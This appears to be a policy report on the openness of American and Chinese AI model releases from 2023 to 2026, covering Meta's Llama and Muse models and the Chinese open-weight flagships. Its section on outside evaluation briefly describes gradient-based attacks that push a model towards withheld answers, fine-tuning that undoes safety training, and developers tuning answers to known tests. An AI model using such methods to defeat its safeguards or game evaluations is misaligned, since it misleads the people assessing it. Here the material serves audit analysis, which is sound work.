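# How open American and Chinese AI developers have been, 2023–2026, and what each country can see of the other's models

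## What open and closed releases let another country see

A large AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's and DeepSeek's chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training on text, images and code. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell its answers, while others put the model online for anyone to download. Between 2023 and 2026, several companies changed their approach. Meta switched from downloadable models to a closed one, then partly switched back. OpenAI published a downloadable model called gpt-oss. Chinese companies released one flagship after another for free download, a flagship being the most capable model a developer has announced at a given date, until some began to withhold theirs.

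Companies decide how openly to release their models largely for commercial reasons, but their decisions also affect what foreign governments can find out. Observability is how well an outside government or researcher can establish what a country's AI models can do. It depends on what a developer releases, when, and to whom, and calling a model "open" doesn't specify any of these.

### Weights, open weights and open source

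A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture and turn a given input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can alter the model and run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

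Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the services of its developer or the developer's partners. "Open source" is a stricter standard than open weights. In the G7 digital ministers' typology (2026), the lowest tier is "weights available", which means that the developer gives away the weights and the code for running them under a licence that restricts their use, for instance to certain countries or to non-commercial purposes. "Open weights" means the same files under an open-source licence. "Open source AI" adds the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share. The top tier requires all of the data. The Open Source Initiative also accepts an account of the data, provided that a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent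 system.

The licence makes little difference to a foreign evaluator, because a clause against commercial use does not make weights any harder to test. "Open-weight" is therefore used here in its ordinary, looser sense, which covers both lower tiers.

### The ladder of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Five levels on such a scale matter to an outside government.

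Outsiders can see least of an internal model, which a developer has trained and may be using itself but has not released. A foreign evaluator can read only what the company chooses to publish about it, which is sometimes nothing, because only a small group inside the company knows that the model exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model produces evidence that an internal one does not, such as user complaints, research papers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They argue that even a company's own regulators cannot independently determine which internal models it has or what those models can do. Foreign governments have even less access. What is known usually comes from the developer. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a risk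 report that it had an internal model apparently stronger than its best released one and did not plan to release it. Companies can also agree to give an outsider access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models.

At the next level of access, a developer lets only selected users work with the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The company published its test results and safety findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but only chosen organisations could use the model, so no one else could repeat the results.

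A closed model on general sale lets another country see much more, because anyone with an account can send it prompts. Evaluators call this black-box access. A foreign laboratory can test the current model itself instead of relying on the developer's claims. But its tests measure the service, which may differ from the model. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A foreign evaluator running cyber tests through the ordinary service would therefore find that Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, far below Mythos 5 without the safeguards.

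Prompting has limits even when no filter intervenes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that there are far too many possible inputs to sample, so results depend on which prompts the evaluator tries. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a particular risk in foreign testing, because every prompt sent to a closed service passes through the developer's servers and the questions may not stay secret for long. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that limits on how many requests a user may send can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result.

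Developers can also withhold basic facts about a model. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies each year on what they disclose, gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others no points for model information, a category that includes size and architecture. Outsiders can occasionally work out such facts, as when researchers inferred the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the company's interface.

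With an open-weight model the evaluator no longer needs the developer. Size and architecture are plain from the files. The evaluator can run the model on private machines, as often as the hardware allows, and the test questions never leave the building. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that weights make possible and prompts do not:

- gradient-based attacks, which calculate the change to an input that would push the model hardest towards an answer it is supposed to withhold;
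- interpretability, the study of the model's internal activity for signs of what it knows;
- fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that the model does not show in normal use.

Fine-tuning matters most for judging how capable a rival's model is. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, and fine-tuning raises that bound closer to what the model can actually do. Some closed developers sell limited fine-tuning, on their own servers and under their rules.

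Outsiders can learn little from a model's weights, however, about how a company made them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30. They belong to a middle group of seven that averaged 36, so the other four (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored for closed flagship models) averaged about 40. By this measure, the closed companies disclosed slightly more. Training data and computing power were among the subjects on which companies of all kinds disclosed least. A foreign analyst with a model's weights can establish what the model does and still not know what it cost, how many chips it took, or whether it scored well on tests because the questions were in its training data.

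Only a fully open model lets an evaluator answer most of those questions. One example is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in public. An evaluator who has the training code and data can search the data for test questions, estimate the cost of training and, with enough hardware, repeat it. The evaluator still cannot see anything else the developer has made.

### Depth, delay and coverage

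Three measures make it possible to compare countries using the ladder. Depth is how closely outsiders can examine a model, from reading about it to altering its weights. Delay is how old the model is by the time they can do so. Coverage is the share of a country's leading models that outsiders can examine at all. Delay differs from capability lag, which is the number of months by which one model trails another in tested ability. A developer can publish a model's weights on launch day, with no delay, even if the model is half a year behind the best in the world.

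The measures can rank two countries differently, as an invented example shows. Countries A and B each have four leading AI companies, with one current model per company. In A, the company with the best model publishes its weights on launch day, while the other three keep their models internal. In B, all four companies sell access to their current models from launch, and the company with the best model also publishes its weights nine months after launch.

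| Measure | Country A | Country B | Easier to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth: what outsiders can do with the best current model | Run it privately and modify it | Send prompts | A |
| Delay before outsiders have the best model's weights | 0 months | 9 months | A |
| Delay before outsiders can send it prompts | 0 months | 0 months | Equal |
| Coverage: current models open to testing of any kind | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | B |
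| Coverage: current models open to testing with weights | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | A |

Country A is more observable for finding hidden abilities in the best model, and country B is more observable for surveying a whole industry.

The choice of measure can also distort an estimate of who is ahead. Suppose that the best models in countries A and B both gain 2 points a month on some test, and that today A's would score 78 and B's 80 if an examiner had full access to each. An analyst in a third country downloads A's model and measures a score of 78. The analyst can reach B's best model only through a service whose filters block some of the questions, so it scores 74 and A appears to lead. If the analyst compares only models with downloadable weights, the newest from B is nine months old and scores 62. B then appears to be 16 points, or eight months, behind, although it is one month ahead.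 The analyst could add nine months of assumed progress to the old score, but the accuracy of the result would depend on that assumption.

Coverage also has a weakness, because outsiders may not know how many models there are in total. If one of B's companies has a secret fifth model, true coverage is 80% rather than 100%, but nobody abroad has any reason to correct the table.

Governments care what releases reveal because they want to know how strong a rival is, and may one day want to check a promise not to build certain capabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the problem that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) invites readers to think of the United States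 and China checking each other's compliance, and expects countries to want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. The obstacles it names are making sure that the evaluator has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Publishing a model's weights largely removes the secrecy problem, because the developer has already given the model away, but it does not show that the evaluator has the right model. Testing a downloaded model can prove that a country has some capability, but not that it has nothing stronger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies data centres unknown to inspectors as the most difficult challenge for any agreement to restrict research, and tests of released models would not reveal them.

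### Openness to the world and openness to a rival

The ladder describes what a developer offers to outsiders in general, but a rival country may get less. A company that runs a closed service can refuse accounts by country, and a government can order it to. According to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it could not provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign persons. A friendly country may get more access than the general public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* on the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a model that most people could not use at the time. The UK could therefore observe Mythos Preview fairly well, while China could hardly observe it by any authorised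 route.

In practice, developers cannot control which countries obtain downloadable weights. A licence that excludes a country may deter a company concerned about legal risk, but it will not stop an intelligence agency or a university laboratory from copying a file. Attempts to restrict downloads to approved people also have a poor record. Solaiman recounts that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. Developers also cannot take back published weights. AISI notes that others can copy them, pass them on and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor their use. A foreign evaluator can therefore return to an old open-weight model years later with better tests, whereas the owner of a closed service can change or retire a model and leave earlier results impossible to check.

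### The position in early 2023

When Solaiman published the survey in February 2023, shortly before Meta released its first Llama model, the most powerful language models were mostly closed. Google and its sister company DeepMind kept more systems fully closed than any other developer. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months in 2019, but by 2023 it sold access to GPT-3 and offered ChatGPT as a hosted service. Open models were mostly small, with fewer than six billion parameters, or came from groups founded to develop models openly, such as the research collective EleutherAI and the BigScience project behind BLOOM. Meta was already something of an exception among large companies because it had made its OPT-175B language model available for download.

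## Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights of its best language models from 2023 to 2025. In April 2026 it launched a closed flagship model. That October it published the weights of a later version, three days after announcing a stronger model that it kept closed. Each of these decisions changed what laboratories in China could do with Meta's best model.

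### Llama, 2023–2024

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Its researchers reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most tests. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down, and from then on anyone in China who wanted to run Llama could do so.

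After the leak, Meta chose to publish the weights of its next model, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. It released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and allowed commercial use free of charge. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which in practice affected a few giants such as Google and Tencent. It also barred everyone from using Llama's answers to improve a rival language model. A separate policy banned military use and espionage. No clause excluded China. Because of these restrictions, Llama belongs in the "weights available" tier of the G7 typology, although Meta always called it open source.

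Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 on 23 July. In Meta's tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released within the previous three months. Anyone could now download a model close to the best that American companies were selling. Meta also dropped its ban on training other models with Llama's answers, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama". It completed the generation with two smaller updates. Llama 3.2, released in September, added models that could read images, and Llama 3.3, released in December, had 70 billion parameters.

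When Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta needed technology that no competitor could cut it off from, as he felt Apple had done with phones, and that an open model would improve faster because many outsiders would build on it. He said giving Llama away would cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. He also responded to the objection that open models help China. He wrote that Chinese spies could steal the weights of closed models, which fit on a thumb drive, so closing models would cut off American universities and start-ups but not Beijing.

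The theft argument is hard to test because a successful theft would stay secret. If Zuckerberg was right, the Chinese state may be able to examine closed American models more easily than official routes suggest. On misuse, Time reported his view that governments and large companies, with more computing power, could use open models to keep smaller bad actors in check. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use Llama for their own purposes.

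### What Chinese users took from Llama

Chinese researchers had a usable local version of the first Llama within weeks of its weights leaking in 2023. A team led by Yiming Cui made it by adding about 20,000 Chinese word fragments to the model's vocabulary, which had covered Chinese poorly, and training it further on Chinese text.

Other developers used only Llama's design. The start-up 01.AI trained its Yi-34B model from scratch in 2023 but used Llama's architecture, and apologised after outside developers noticed that it had renamed some of the components. DeepSeek wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of its first large language model mostly followed Llama's. A year later it released six small models alongside its R1 reasoning model, two built on Llama weights and four on Alibaba's Qwen. By then Chinese companies had several models to build on, and Llama was not the main one.

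If Meta had withheld Llama's weights, Cui's team could not have done its work. 01.AI could still have copied the architecture, because Meta described it in a public paper.

The best-known Chinese use of Llama was military. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters could not establish whether the army had used ChatBIT. It also found a paper by researchers at a state aerospace company who had used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics.

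Meta replied that any use by the army was unauthorised and broke its policy, and that a single outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. Its head of AI research pointed out that the ChatBIT team had used only 100,000 military dialogues, while a normal training run uses trillions of word fragments. That is a fair criticism of ChatBIT's military value. But Meta's policy had not prevented the use, and Reuters could report it only because the researchers had published their work. Days later, Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

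For about two years, China could see as much of Meta's flagship models as anyone else outside the company, because Meta released the full weights on launch day.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each word fragment. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time. Their licence kept the 700-million-user rule and withheld the rights to both models from companies and individuals based in the European Union, but not from those in China.

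Maverick's reputation suffered within days. Meta had advertised that it ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the version that earned this rank was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and not published. When the site tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. If Maverick had been closed, outsiders would have found it much harder to discover that there were two versions.

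Meta also announced a third model, Behemoth, with almost 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active at a time. Meta published some favorable scores for it while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it, so for the first time in the Llama series, outsiders could not check the company's claims about its largest model.

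In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The New York Times reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Wang and other senior members of the group had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model. Meta responded that its position on open source had not changed and that it expected to train both open and closed models.

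On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a short public letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. On a call with investors the same day, he gave a second reason for caution: some models had become so big that few outsiders could use them, and publishing those might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to share leading open models.

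### The closed Muse Spark

Reports of a closed model became more specific that winter. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said Meta expected to launch a model codenamed Avocado in the spring and might sell it as a closed product. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that Meta's team was training Avocado with help from other companies' open models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

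On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and The Decoder reported that selected customers could try a private API, which let their own software send prompts to the model. Meta published no weights and did not disclose the model's size. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as strong in some health and image tests but weak in coding and agentic work, meaning long tasks a model carries out using other software.

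On launch day, Meta did not present the change as permanent. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### Why Meta retreated

Journalists most often attribute Meta's retreat from open models to Llama 4's poor reception. According to The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg report, insiders said that support for open models weakened inside Meta after Llama 4 disappointed. The timing fits, since the new laboratory, the new leadership and Zuckerberg's warning all came within four months of the release. But while a poor model gives a company reason to build a better one, it gives little reason to stop publishing, because a company whose model is behind has few secrets to protect. Llama 4 may have mattered more because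 it discredited Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness would make Llama improve faster.

Rivals had built on Llama, and Zuckerberg said publicly that Meta worried about helping competitors. CNBC reported in December 2025, again from unnamed sources, that some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture. Withholding the weights would not necessarily have prevented this, because an architecture can also spread through a research paper. The worry makes more sense for future models, because once Meta was spending enough to build a model that competitors would want, publishing it would give them the result of that spending. If Bloomberg's sources were right about Avocado, Meta had itself been taking advantage of its competitors' openness.

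Revenue is a better-supported explanation, because Meta acted on it. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that selling access was not Meta's business. On 9 July 2026 the company announced an upgraded model in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and opened the Meta Model API, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* calls its first paid access to its models. A company that sells a model has a reason to stop other hosts from offering it for less. But Meta kept Muse Spark closed for three months before it offered the general public a paid service, so immediate sales cannot have been the only reason.

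Safety is the reason Meta has given most consistently. Zuckerberg cited it in July 2025. Shortly before Muse Spark's launch, Axios' *Scoop* reported from unnamed sources that Meta wanted to check for new safety risks before publishing open versions. They also said Meta wanted to keep some parts proprietary, a commercial aim. Meta's later behaviour is compatible with both motives. It spent months giving Muse Spark additional safety training before publishing it, as one would expect if safety was a real concern, but the delay also protected the paid service.

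The new leadership probably affected the timing. Wang arrived in June 2025, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and its most prominent defender of open models, announced in November that he would leave. Yet Axios describes Wang as wanting to offer developers an American-made open option and keep only some of the largest models closed. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares and had already expressed doubts about publishing everything, so the staff changes can explain little beyond what he already wanted.

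The evidence suggests that Llama 4 led Meta to start again, and that the cost made it want to keep the result for itself. Safety also seems to have been a reason, but how much it mattered is unknown. Most claims about Meta's internal motives come from unnamed people.

### The partial return

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Meta's far larger flagship, Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use without a fee or a limit on the number of users. No Llama licence was as free.

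On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, in which he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles to American ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) interprets this as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models had come close to the American frontier. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discussed. Meta also promised to publish, within weeks, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

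Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. That is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. It handles text, images, audio and video, and accepts up to a million word fragments at once.

The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software free of charge. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Products built on the model must carry a label with its name, and the licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. Meta had aimed Llama's user limit at a handful of giant companies.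 The revenue rule applies to much smaller ones, but only if they compete with Meta in selling the model. This is further evidence that revenue had become important to Meta.

Three days before this release, Meta had announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, built on larger and stronger foundations than Muse Spark. Customers can use Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code, but Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta intends to keep Wonder proprietary.

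Wang explained the policy in an interview carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026). He said Meta would not usually open its strongest models, for reasons of safety and capability, but intended to keep publishing good ones. He also said that most of the world's AI would run on open models, and that those models should come from the United States.

### Why it came back

Commentators offered several motives in August. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that Meta had noticed how much customers were paying to run AI and how much they wanted to control it. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness gave it a political argument for public and government support. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) has a similarly sceptical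 title.

These accounts may explain why Meta emphasized the return so heavily that summer, but the plan was older. Axios' sources had described it before Muse Spark came out, and Zuckerberg had confirmed it publicly on launch day. Both had also allowed for the result, since the sources expected the largest models to stay closed. So the closed launch in April looks more like the first half of a mixed strategy than a decision Meta later regretted. Meta might still have let the promise lapse if Chinese open models had been weaker.

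Kitson raises another possible motive, the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. Muse Spark Open probably gained little from this exemption, which covers genuinely open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Its licence restricts hosting and bans whole fields of use, so it is unlikely to qualify.

Meta's conduct only partly fits its stated principle. If the greatest danger is that a few companies control the strongest AI, keeping Wonder closed adds to that danger. Meta could answer that anyone can pay to use Wonder, but the same is true of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Wang's argument about American leadership fits the facts better, because it requires only that the best open model be American, which allows American companies to keep stronger models closed.

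### Muse Spark Open beside Chinese models

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far, and Meta's own results support that. The model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents doing office work, about twice the 31.1 scored by Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Its results against Chinese models were mixed. The scores below come from Meta's table, as Riley and 凤凰网 report it. Kimi K3 is Moonshot's model, GLM 5.3 is Z.ai's and Qwen3.8 is Alibaba's.

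| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark Open | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | Office work by agents | 61.8 | All lower |
| MCP-Atlas | Choosing the right tools from 220 | 89.2 | All lower |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding and other command-line work | 76.4 | Kimi K3 scored 85; GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also higher |
| Long software projects | Sustained engineering work | Behind | Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 higher |
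| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | Behind | Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 higher |

Meta's table is more credible because it shows Meta losing three of five comparisons, but it may still make the model look better than it is, since Meta chose which tests to publish. An outside ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis was less favourable. It gave Muse Spark Open 39 points on its general index, according to *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* ("Just released: America's strongest open model! Would it rank only seventh in China?"), a 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 and GLM-5.3 scored 45. Kimi K3 was also ahead, and even Ling-3.1-flash, which Ant Group had just published, scored 41.

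The smaller Glimmer had been more competitive in its class. In the results that Hugging Face published, it beat Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B on 12 of 22 capability tests and lost on the other 10.

Muse Spark Open was of limited use to Chinese developers as a base to build on, because better Chinese models were available. Kitson reports that Wang still expected them to use it and thought that would be good. Chinese evaluators have a different reason to download it, since until October nobody outside Meta's chosen partners could examine the internals of a large model from the company's rebuilt programme.

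### How long China had to wait

The delay before the open release depends on which Muse model one counts from. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Code around 5 August and released the open version about ten weeks later. That was 190 days after the original Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has not published.

| Model | Closed launch | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No; later version on 15 October | 190 days to the later version |
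| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | No; later version on 15 October | 98 days to the later version |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | About 5 August 2026 | 15 October, as Muse Spark Open | About 71 days |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 12 October 2026 | No | Open-ended |
| Muse Glimmer | None | 10 August 2026 | None |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | No | Open-ended |

Before August, a Chinese laboratory could read Meta's published results for Muse Spark and send the model prompts through an account obtained in another country. Beijing blocks Facebook and Meta's other main services, so this took some effort. Older Llama models were still available, but Meta had since rebuilt the programme that produced them, so a laboratory could learn little about the new programme from them.

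Glimmer improved matters slightly, because its design was visible and a laboratory could run it on a single data-centre chip or retrain it fully on eight. But anyone who used it to estimate Muse Spark's capabilities would have guessed far too low. Glimmer scored 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 75.5 on MCP-Atlas, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and 89.2 two months later.

Muse Spark Open is a large Muse model that a Chinese evaluator could examine in full with few obstacles. Mixpeek, a software vendor, describes the download from Hugging Face as gated, which normally means users must register and accept conditions. A university department could afford the hardware, since Meta showed the model running on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 1.6 terabytes, so that demonstration must have used a compressed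 version, which could score slightly lower. Meta also supplied software for training the model further.

The open model differs from what Meta sells in two ways. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that Meta gave it extra safety training to make up for the loss of the filters around the hosted service. A test of its hacking ability, for instance, might therefore understate what Muse Spark 1.2 could do, unless the evaluator used fine-tuning to undo some of that training. Meta was also already selling a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, when it released the open model. PyTorch notes that the two versions share a base model, the product of the main training run before developers refine it. The open model is therefore a good starting point for estimating what version 1.3 can do, though it lacks that version's later refinements.

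Nothing comparable is available for Wonder, whose base model is larger. Meta reported in its announcement that Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from its results on familiar tasks and the record of the older Muse Spark 1.3. Estimating Wonder's abilities by testing Muse Spark Open and adding a few months of progress may therefore be unreliable. A Chinese evaluator would have to send prompts to Wonder itself.

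Meta's next release was also closed. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026), dated 9 November, presents Muse Ember, a cheap model for routine agent work. Meta offers it through its API and mentions no download. Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' index, three points below Muse Spark Open's score in October. If the index did not change in between, then in less than a month the smallest model Meta sells scored nearly as high as the largest one it gives away.

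## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai: start-ups that published their best models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, two of the models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding, come from Chinese start-ups. Like their better-known competitor DeepSeek, both companies published the weights of one flagship model after another while Meta was moving away from open weights. DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded in Hangzhou. Yang Zhilin and several colleagues started Moonshot in Beijing the same year. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 under the name Zhipu, which it still uses in China.

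### From same-day downloads to a two-week wait

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, made by training V3's base model to reason step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Anyone could download R1 the day it was announced, although DeepSeek had offered a closed preview on its website two months earlier.

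DeepSeek updated these models through 2025 and replaced them in April 2026 with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its next numbered release was V4.1-Flash, part of the cheaper Flash line. Franzen reports that it has 552 billion parameters and that DeepSeek published its weights at launch in September (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). TechNode reports that a stronger version followed on 17 October (*DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026), and Brand and Lambert include that version in their round-up of open models (*Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026).

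Moonshot started as a closed company, known for a chatbot called Kimi that could read very long documents. It changed course on 11 July 2025 by publishing Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. On 16 July 2026, it announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) confirms in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they appeared that day. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release a day after that deadline.

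Z.ai published GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in mid-June. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

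| Model | Parameters | Announced | Weights | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 26 December 2024 | Same day | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 20 January 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 11 July 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 28 July 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 753 billion | Mid-June 2026 | By 16 June | A few at most |
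| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | About 10 September 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November | 13 at most |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 23 November 2026 | Planned | Open-ended |

GLM-5.4 is the exception at the time of writing. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave it to subscribers of its coding service, and planned to open the API after a safety assessment and to publish the weights "responsibly". The API opened on 2 December, but IT之家's report on the launch, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), doesn't mention a download of the weights.

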